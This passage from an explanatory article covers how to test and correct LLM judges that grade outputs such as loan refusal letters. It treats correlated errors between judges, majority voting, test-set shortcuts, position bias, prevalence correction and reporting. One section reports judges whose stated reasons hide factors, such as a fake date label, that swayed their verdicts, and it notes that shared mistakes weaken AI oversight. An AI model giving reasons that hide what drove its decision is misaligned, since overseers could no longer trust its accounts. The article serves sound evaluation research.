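Independent judges without further training on the dataset were the most reliable. Their average rank was 4.15 (lower is better), and their rates correlated with the human rates at 0.47. Distilled judges had an average rank of 5.58 and a correlation of 0.38. Independent judges with further training on the dataset did worse, at 5.86 and 0.29, although they were among the best at labelling the original texts. A majority vote of all the judges didn't reliably improve agreement with people. Even the best judge's rate differed from the human rate by 22.78% on average.

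This supports choosing an unrelated judge, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the judge's relation to the generator. The independent judges included large models such as Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large, which may have done well because they were more capable. A judge can also match the human rate while mislabelling many texts. If people find that 36 of 45 edits changed the label, a judge could identify 27 of those 36, wrongly count the 9 edits that didn't change it, and report the same rate of 80% while being wrong about 18 texts.

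The result also applies only loosely to explanations. Counterfactuals can explain a model by showing what would change its prediction, but the ones in this study serve mainly as training data, so the test was whether the true label had changed. An evaluator can check a counterfactual explanation without a judge by running the explained model on the edited text.

### Measuring shared mistakes

Models from different families can still make similar mistakes. The simplest measure of similarity is the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, but accurate models score highly on this by chance. Two models with 90% accuracy and independent errors would both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, a total of 82%. A measure called error consistency corrects for this chance agreement in the same way as Cohen's kappa. If another two models with 90% accuracy were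 both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, their error consistency would be (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refine this measure for multiple-choice questions. Their version, CAPA, counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to every option. Observed agreement is the chance that the models would pick the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. Expected agreement assumes each model spreads its remaining probability evenly over the wrong options. If two models each give the correct option an average probability of 0.7 on four-option questions, the expected agreement is 0.7² + 0.3²/3 = 0.52. An observed agreement of 0.64 would then give a CAPA of (0.64 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.25.

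Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. For each judge, the correlation between score and similarity was still 0.35 to 0.65 after controlling for the models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct but only 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

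The researchers also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. This evidence is correlational and comes from multiple-choice questions, but a newer study of judges found a similar pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested judges on pairs of answers from RewardBench. The average error correlation was 0.56 among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, compared with 0.20 among five small open models.

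Two stronger judges are still both wrong less often, because each makes fewer mistakes. If two judges each have error rate e and their errors have correlation ρ, both are wrong on a fraction e² + ρe(1 − e) of items. With the average accuracies in that study, this is about 16% for two of the small models and 5% for two of the strong ones. But when one strong judge is wrong, the other is also wrong about 60% of the time, so adding the second judge would miss most of the first one's mistakes.

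### Why majority voting needs independent errors

Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. A majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6%.

With five judges, the figure is 94.2%. By the same reasoning, Condorcet's jury theorem holds that a majority becomes almost certain to be right as more independent voters join, provided each is right more than half the time.

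If all three judges always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80% of the time. Suppose instead that they all give the same verdict on half the items and judge the rest independently. The correlation between their errors is then 0.5, and the majority is right 84.8% of the time, halfway between 80% and the 89.6% that fully independent judges would reach. A single judge with 85% accuracy would do slightly better.

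Taking a majority vote of independent judges reduces accuracy if each judge is usually wrong, just as averaging repeated runs did for the weak judge in the earlier model. If each judge is right 38% of the time, a majority of three is right 32% of the time.

### Repeated votes from one model

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* tested panels made up of repeated verdicts from a single judge. On LLMBar, repeated votes from Qwen3 models had error correlations of 0.944 to 0.972. With correlations this high, a judge is either nearly always right or nearly always wrong on almost every item, so more votes rarely change the majority. Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy was 0.463 with one vote, 0.475 with three and 0.482 with five.

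If the votes of a judge with 46.3% accuracy had been independent, taking the majority would have lowered accuracy to about 44% with three votes and 43% with five. The high correlation between votes prevented this decline but also prevented any large improvement. One vote from the next larger Qwen3 model scored 0.617. That model has about 2.4 times as many parameters, so its vote should take less computation than three votes from the smaller one.

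MiniMax's repeated votes were less correlated (0.664 to 0.706) but still far from independent. Juries that mixed model families were also less accurate than they would have been if their errors were independent.

The study also tested debate, in which two judges exchange rebuttals before a final verdict. Qwen3-4B paired with GLM-5.1 reached 0.897, compared with 0.900 for GLM-5.1 alone. The result is hard to interpret because the software replaced unreadable verdicts with a default and did not record how often this happened.

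### Panels from different developers

The effective number of judges expresses how much independent evidence a panel provides. For n judges with average error correlation ρ, it is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes the panel equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

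Using judges from different companies did little to prevent shared errors. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a correlation of 0.603. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between LLM judges and a different kind of judge, which it calls a decision model.

The best single judge roughly matched Kohli's panel on one dataset (71.8% against 72.0%) and beat it on two others (84.2% against 77.7%, and 91.2% against 88.7%). Kohli picked the best judge using the same items on which its accuracy was measured, which slightly favours that judge. Some of the "errors" may reflect ambiguous sentences, since the correct label was the one most of 100 people chose. Even on items where people largely agreed, though, the panel was equivalent to only 2.67 judges.

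The effective number describes the strength of the evidence, not the majority's accuracy. In one experiment, Hossain and colleagues reversed the correct labels on items that a group of judges with similar weaknesses had supported. As they reversed more labels, the effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0 while the majority became less accurate. A panel can therefore look diverse even when one group of similar judges decides its wrong verdicts.

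### When to pay for a panel

Hossain and colleagues also compared panels on two collections of answer pairs. The table shows the average accuracy of each panel's members and the accuracy of their majority vote.

| Panel | RewardBench, average judge | RewardBench, majority | PKU-SafeRLHF, average judge | PKU-SafeRLHF, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 70.5% | 65% | 69.0% |
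| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 92% | 93.3% | 71% | 68.0% |
| Six frontier models | 89% | 90.0% | 68% | 67.3% |
| Six frontier and five small models | 78% | 91.5% | 67% | 71.3% |

Voting helped the small models by 4 or 5 points, but on RewardBench, replacing them with one strong judge would have helped far more. The panel of eleven did no better than an average member of the GPT, Claude and Grok panel on RewardBench, and about as well on PKU-SafeRLHF. With only 300 PKU-SafeRLHF pairs, differences of 2 or 3 points on that dataset could be due to chance.

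Other evidence also favours panels. Kohli reports that panels of smaller, varied models outperformed single large judges on six datasets in work by Verga and colleagues (2024), but notes that this work compared panels with the average judge rather than the best one. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Failures at Automating the Identification of Poor Quality Outputs*, studied free-form text, which is closer to explanations. Panels were better than a single model at finding poor outputs, but panels of cheap models agreed less well with developers than panels of frontier models did.

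A panel is therefore most useful when several judges are about equally good but make different mistakes, and the evaluator has no trusted labels to show which is best. A panel can also dilute a judge's preference for its own model family. In *Who Judges Matters*, changing which families were on the panel altered 18.5% of pairwise outcomes relative to a balanced panel. An evaluator comparing a Qwen generator with a Llama generator might leave both families off the panel, or at least give them equal weight.

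Money is better spent on a single, more capable judge than on repeated votes from one weak model or a panel whose members usually fail on the items in question. Neither a stronger judge nor more votes will help if the judges lack the information they need. For example, nine judges who haven't been given the lender's rule may unanimously pass explanation B.

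## How to test a judge and correct its scores

Before relying on a judge, an evaluator can find many of these problems by running it on explanations that people have already checked for faithfulness. Suppose several generators write refusal letters for the lender, and the evaluator wants to know what share of each generator's letters is faithful to the decision. The judge sees a letter, the lender's rule and the applicant's figures. It passes the letter if the rule and figures support every reason given, and fails it otherwise.

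The evaluator should settle the judge's whole set-up before testing it. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) defines a judge as the model version, the template that wraps the prompt, the grading instructions, the text-generation settings, the program that reads the verdict and the software that runs the model. Changing any of these creates a new judge, which needs its own test.

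### A two-by-two set of letters

For each of 100 real refusals, the evaluator prepares the four versions described earlier, which combine faithful or hallucinated content with fluent or awkward prose.

People who have the rule and the applicant's file then check every letter without knowing which version they are reading. They also confirm that the fluent and awkward versions make the same claims, because polishing can easily add a claim. For example, the opening "After reviewing all aspects of your finances" is false if the lender looks only at income.

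When Chen and colleagues padded scientific claims, annotators decided that 67.4% of the first 46 padded sentences no longer made the original claim. Three revisions of the prompt didn't help, but a program that rejected certain phrases cut the share to 10.9%.

Suppose the judge then makes the following errors on the letters. The figures are invented.

| | Fluent letters | Awkward letters |
|---|---|---|
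| Faithful letters wrongly failed | 10% | 10% |
| Hallucinated letters wrongly passed | 60% | 30% |

The judge is right about 72.5% of the letters overall, but it passes more than half of the fluent hallucinated ones. If the test set had contained only fluent faithful letters and awkward hallucinated ones, the judge's accuracy would have been 80% and this failure would not have shown up. Comparing verdicts along a row of the table measures invariance, and comparing them down a column measures construct sensitivity.

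With 100 letters in each cell, the 95% interval is about 50% to 70% for the fluent hallucinations and 21% to 39% for the awkward ones. With 20 letters in each cell, the intervals would widen to about 39% to 81% and 10% to 50%, so the test could easily miss the difference. The evaluator should also have people label some unedited letters from each generator, since real hallucinations may be harder to notice than ones written for a test.

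### Testing the labels too

A test set can have correct labels and still fail to show whether a judge detects hallucinations. If the evaluator creates every hallucination by adding a false remark, each hallucinated letter will be longer than its faithful counterpart. A judge could then get a perfect score by failing the longer letter in each pair, without checking either letter against the lender's rule. To prevent this, the evaluator should create some hallucinations by replacing the true reason with a false one of similar length, and should add an extra true sentence to some faithful letters.

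Public test sets have similar weaknesses. Chen and colleagues trained simple predictors to guess which of two answers in a set was labeled as better, using features such as length, punctuation, formatting and short strings of characters. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Label set | Accuracy from surface features | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (human votes) | 67.4% | 0.348 |
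| RewardBench | 62.4% | 0.249 |
| RewardBench 2 | 62.4% | 0.248 |
| RM-Bench | 54.7% | 0.095 |

On MT-Bench, a judge that agrees with people about 80% of the time beats a predictor that uses only surface features of the answers by only about 13 percentage points. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting this kind of margin. Their measure, validation power, is the agreement that people reach minus the agreement that surface features alone can reach.

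Controlling one feature of a test set can create a new shortcut. RewardBench limited the length of preferred answers to keep judges from benefiting from a preference for long ones. In the released set, the preferred answer is longer in only 40.3% of pairs, so a judge that always chooses the shorter answer would be right 59.7% of the time.

High agreement with these labels is therefore weak evidence that a judge checks content. The labels may still be right, because people may have good reasons for preferring longer or better formatted answers. LLM judges also may not use the same shortcuts as the predictors, which learned from each set's own labels and did much worse in the two cases where Chen and colleagues could test them on another set.

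*RM-Bench* (2024) varies style within pairs so that a judge can't score well on style preference alone. Each pair has a better and a worse answer, both written at three levels of elaboration, which gives nine comparisons. The better answer is more elaborate in three, plainer in three and equally elaborate in three. A judge that always picks the more elaborate answer gets three right and three wrong and has to guess on the rest, so its expected accuracy is 50%.

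On RM-Bench, even the leading reward models of 2024 struggled to beat chance when style favored the worse answer. The two-by-two set applies the same idea to faithfulness. An evaluator can check the set by training a simple predictor on the letters' surface features and confirming that the predictor does no better than guessing.

### Null pairs and swapped order

If the judge compares letters in pairs, the evaluator should include some null pairs, in which both letters are identical and the correct verdict is a tie. Usami and colleagues call any other verdict on these pairs "dark current", after the signal a light sensor produces in the dark.

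Two Qwen models judged 102 null pairs, each made of two copies of the same answer, once with neutral instructions and once with stricter ones. Neither model ever preferred one copy to the other. When the same models compared a better answer with a worse one, they chose correctly 82% and 87% of the time with neutral instructions, but only 59% and 79% with the stricter ones. Passing the null test therefore doesn't show that a judge can recognize the better answer, and a judge that always declares a tie would also pass.

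The fluent and awkward versions of a letter provide a harder test, because they make the same claims in different words. A judge asked only about faithfulness should again declare a tie. If it doesn't, swapping the order shows whether it is responding to style or position. Usami and colleagues ran a similar test on 60 pairs of differently worded answers that met the same requirements. Llama 3.1 8B had declared a tie on all 40 identical pairs of ordinary text, but it picked a winner every time in this test. In 58 of the 60 pairs, it chose the same position in both orders. Qwen2.5-14B chose the same position in 32 pairs and the same answer in 27.

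Blank letters should be counted separately. Llama 3.1 8B picked a winner in all 80 pairs of empty or whitespace-only letters. Pooling these with the ordinary null pairs would give a false preference rate of 67%, even though the judge made no such errors on real text.

Swapping the order of two explanations can reveal a position bias that repeating the same comparison misses. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash repeated their verdicts with a reliability above 0.95, yet both favored one position, moving that position's win rate away from 50% by 19 points for Qwen and 12.5 points for Gemini.

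### Ranking the generators with another judge

The evaluator should then rank the generators with a second judge, preferably from a developer that made neither the first judge nor the generators. When two judges disagree about whether to pass a letter, exactly one of them is right. If they disagree on 150 of 1,000 letters, people need to label only those 150 to find out which judge is more accurate on the whole set. Those labels don't show the mistakes that both judges make, so people also need to check a sample of the letters on which the judges agree.

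A public leaderboard is a poor guide to which judge will do better. Norman and colleagues found that 11 of 21 judges moved by at least four places between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B moved the most, falling from 5th on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench. Some of this movement means little, because neighbouring judges on MT-Bench differed by only 0.006 in kappa on average. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 stayed in the top three on all three benchmarks.

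### Correcting the pass rate

A judge fails some faithful letters and passes some hallucinated ones, so the share it passes usually differs from the share that is faithful. If the evaluator knows how often each error occurs, a standard correction can recover the true share. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test.

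Sensitivity is the share of faithful letters that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of unfaithful letters that it fails. Let θ be the true share of faithful letters. The observed pass rate combines correct passes with mistaken ones:

observed = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity).

Collecting the terms that contain θ gives

observed = (1 − specificity) + θ × (sensitivity + specificity − 1),

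and solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose one generator writes awkward letters and the judge passes 60% of them. In the two-by-two test, the judge had a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 on awkward letters. The corrected pass rate is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.3/0.6, or 50%.

Another generator writes fluent letters, and the judge passes 60% of those too. The judge's sensitivity is still 0.9, but its specificity on fluent letters is only 0.4, so the corrected share is (0.6 + 0.4 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.4 − 1) = 0/0.3, or 0%.

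Counting the letters confirms both results. Among 1,000 awkward letters, the judge passes 450 of the 500 faithful ones and 150 of the 500 hallucinated ones, for a total of 600. It also passes 600 of 1,000 fluent letters. An evaluator who estimated specificity only on awkward letters would report that both generators are faithful half the time, even though all the fluent letters are hallucinated.

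### What the correction assumes

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the formula to LLM judges and provide confidence intervals for its results. Their method allows the share of good outputs to differ between the human-labelled sample and the outputs being graded, but assumes that the judge's error rates are the same in both. They suggest accounting for factors such as length or style that may affect the judge's errors. In the loan example, this means correcting the scores for fluent and awkward letters separately, then weighting the results by how common each style is.

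The correction also becomes unstable as its denominator, Youden's J, approaches zero. At J = 0, the judge passes faithful and unfaithful letters at the same rate, so the pass rate gives no information about faithfulness. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) therefore requires a nonzero J. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the standard correction assumes the judge does better than random guessing, and proposes an alternative based on constrained maximum likelihood.

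The variance formula from Lee and colleagues shows the effect of J. Let p be the observed pass rate on n letters, and let m₀ and m₁ be the numbers of unfaithful and faithful letters that people labelled to estimate the judge's specificity (q₀) and sensitivity (q₁). The variance of the corrected share is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / J².

With 1,000 judged letters and 100 labelled letters of each kind, the 95% interval for the awkward generator is about 40% to 60%. For the fluent generator, it is 0% to about 34%, even though the evaluator used the right specificity. The raw pass rate has a much narrower interval, about 57% to 63%, but it estimates the wrong quantity.

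Using the judge may not be worthwhile here. If people labelled 200 random letters from the awkward generator and the evaluator ignored the judge, the margin of error would be about 7 points. The corrected estimate uses the same number of human labels, but its margin is 10 points, or 9 with unlimited judge verdicts. Lee and colleagues found a similar result on Chatbot Arena, where none of seven judges gave a more precise corrected estimate than human labels alone. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini did give a more precise estimate. These results fit the earlier limit on how many trusted labels a judge can replace.

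*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of peer review, used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of review comments were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, the model recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers used these rates to correct its verdicts on 65,704 pairs, and they list assuming constant error rates as a limitation.

The size of the labelled sample matters most when the property is rare. If GPT-5.4 had called 5% of the pairs similar, the corrected share would have been 2.2%. One more mistake on the dissimilar pairs would have reduced it to 0.9%, and one fewer would have raised it to 3.4%.

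The correction cannot work if the judge finds no problems at all. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge that monitored a system for customer transactions but detected only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. In one batch, the judge reported no failures, which could mean either that nothing went wrong or that it missed every failure. Only independent human checks can show which. The same applies if a judge passes every letter from a generator.

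### When a corrected comparison gets the winner wrong

Comparing generators is riskier than estimating one generator's pass rate, because the judge may make different errors on each. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this with questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known answers. On the biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The paper compared this lead with estimates that used Mistral Large as the judge.

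| Method | Gemma's lead (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Corrected with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The raw verdicts put the wrong model ahead, and correcting both models' scores with the same error rates more than doubled the apparent gap. As the judge, Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so no single set of error rates could fit both. Using separate error rates for each model avoided a confident but wrong conclusion, but the resulting interval was too wide to be useful.

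PPI++ (short for prediction-powered inference) starts from human labels on each generator's own outputs. Its estimate is

share of labelled outputs that are good + λ × (judge's pass rate on all outputs − its pass rate on the labelled ones).

For example, people might find 48% of a random sample of one generator's letters faithful. If the judge passes 58% of that sample and 60% of all the letters, and λ is 0.5, the estimate is 49%. The method sets λ to reduce the variance, so a judge with uninformative verdicts gets little weight and the estimate stays close to the human labels. PPI++ was the only method in the table that put the right model ahead, although it overstated the lead and its interval did not contain the true value.

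Fiedler recommends reporting J for each generator and the difference between them. If J is low or the difference is large, the evaluator should make a weaker claim rather than look for the estimator that gives the best result. A small difference doesn't prove that a shared correction is safe. On the maths questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the data were compatible with no difference in J, but the shared correction still wrongly put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

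The study graded answers, but the same arithmetic applies to explanations. For the loan letters, the safest approach is to label a random sample from every generator and use those labels to correct that generator's results. The two-by-two set can't replace this sample, because the evaluator chose the set's mix of styles and hallucinations.

### Whether a judge's reasons reveal a bad judge

Most judges can give reasons for a verdict, and reading them may take less effort than other tests. The reasons sometimes reveal an obvious mistake, such as when a judge passes explanation B because the remark about savings "adds useful detail". But the reasons are themselves self-explanations, so they may not describe what influenced the verdict.

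Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested this by attaching made-up labels to pairs of texts. For example, they might label one answer as written in 2025 and the other as written in 1950. They then swapped the labels and measured how much the judge's choices shifted. Half of the texts came from ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations that people wrote on Reddit, so the result is more relevant to explanations than most.

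| Judge and label, on ELI5 | Shift in choices (points) | Reasons that mention the label |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, date | 30 | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B, date | 37 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, date | 37 | 46% |
| Qwen3-235B, date | 32 | 57% |
| Qwen3-235B, author's ethnicity | −3 | 46% |

The date often influenced the choices of GPT-4o and Llama, but neither ever mentioned it. Qwen frequently mentioned the author's ethnicity when it had almost no effect on its choices. A reader who relied on the reasons would have missed the date's influence on the first two judges and wrongly suspected that ethnicity influenced the third. The judges are now fairly old, and each dataset had only 100 pairs. The prompt also asked for a brief reason, so a judge may have left out minor factors, but a shift of 30 points does not seem minor.

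*Faithful or Fabricated?* found that judges' reasons could change even when their verdicts stayed the same. The researchers had five judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters compare two summaries with equivalent content, and falsely labelled which kind of system had written each one. With the plain prompt, the verdicts hardly moved towards the false labels. Yet when the verdict didn't change, the wording of the reasons matched the label in about 43% of cases for Mistral 7B and 25% to 35% for Llama 3.1 8B. For the other three judges, the figure was at most about 10%. The researchers scored this match automatically and gave no confidence intervals.

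The same study tried a stricter procedure that required the judge to write notes quoting the relevant passages, then base its scores only on those notes. The judges identified equivalent summaries as equivalent 82% to 94% of the time with this procedure, but almost never with the plain prompt. Padding and a confident tone also affected them less. When the judges were only told to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding, both affected them more than with the plain prompt.

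For the loan letters, the evaluator could require the judge to list each reason in a letter and quote the line of the rule that supports it. A program can check that the quoted line exists, and a person can check that it supports the reason. No line supports the remark about savings in letter B. These notes are useful even if they don't describe how the judge reached its verdict, because others can verify them.

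Another test is to edit the judge's notes and see whether the score changes. If an evaluator deletes the note about savings and the judge still gives B the same low score, the note probably didn't lower the score. Terentowicz, Lango and Dusek (2025), in *How (un)faithful are explainable LLM-based NLG metrics?*, ran this kind of test on judges that mark the faulty parts of a text, and found that several popular ones did not consistently explain their scores faithfully.

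### What to report

A reader can't assess a judge's scores from the name of the model and a single accuracy figure. A report on the loan letters should state:

- the exact version of the judge, its settings, the dates of the runs and how the software handled ties, blank letters and unreadable verdicts;
- the full prompt, including the definition of faithfulness;
- the evidence shown to the judge, such as the lender's rule and the applicant's figures, and anything relevant that it did not see;
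- who labelled the test letters, what they could see, how often they agreed, and how well surface features alone predicted the labels;
- the judge's sensitivity and specificity for fluent and awkward letters and for each generator, with the number of letters behind each figure;
- the raw pass rates and any corrected ones, with the method of correction, whether generators shared the same error rates, and intervals that include the uncertainty from the labelled sample;
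- the results for null pairs and swapped order, if the judge compared letters in pairs;
- the ranking of the generators under at least one other judge, even if it contradicts the first.
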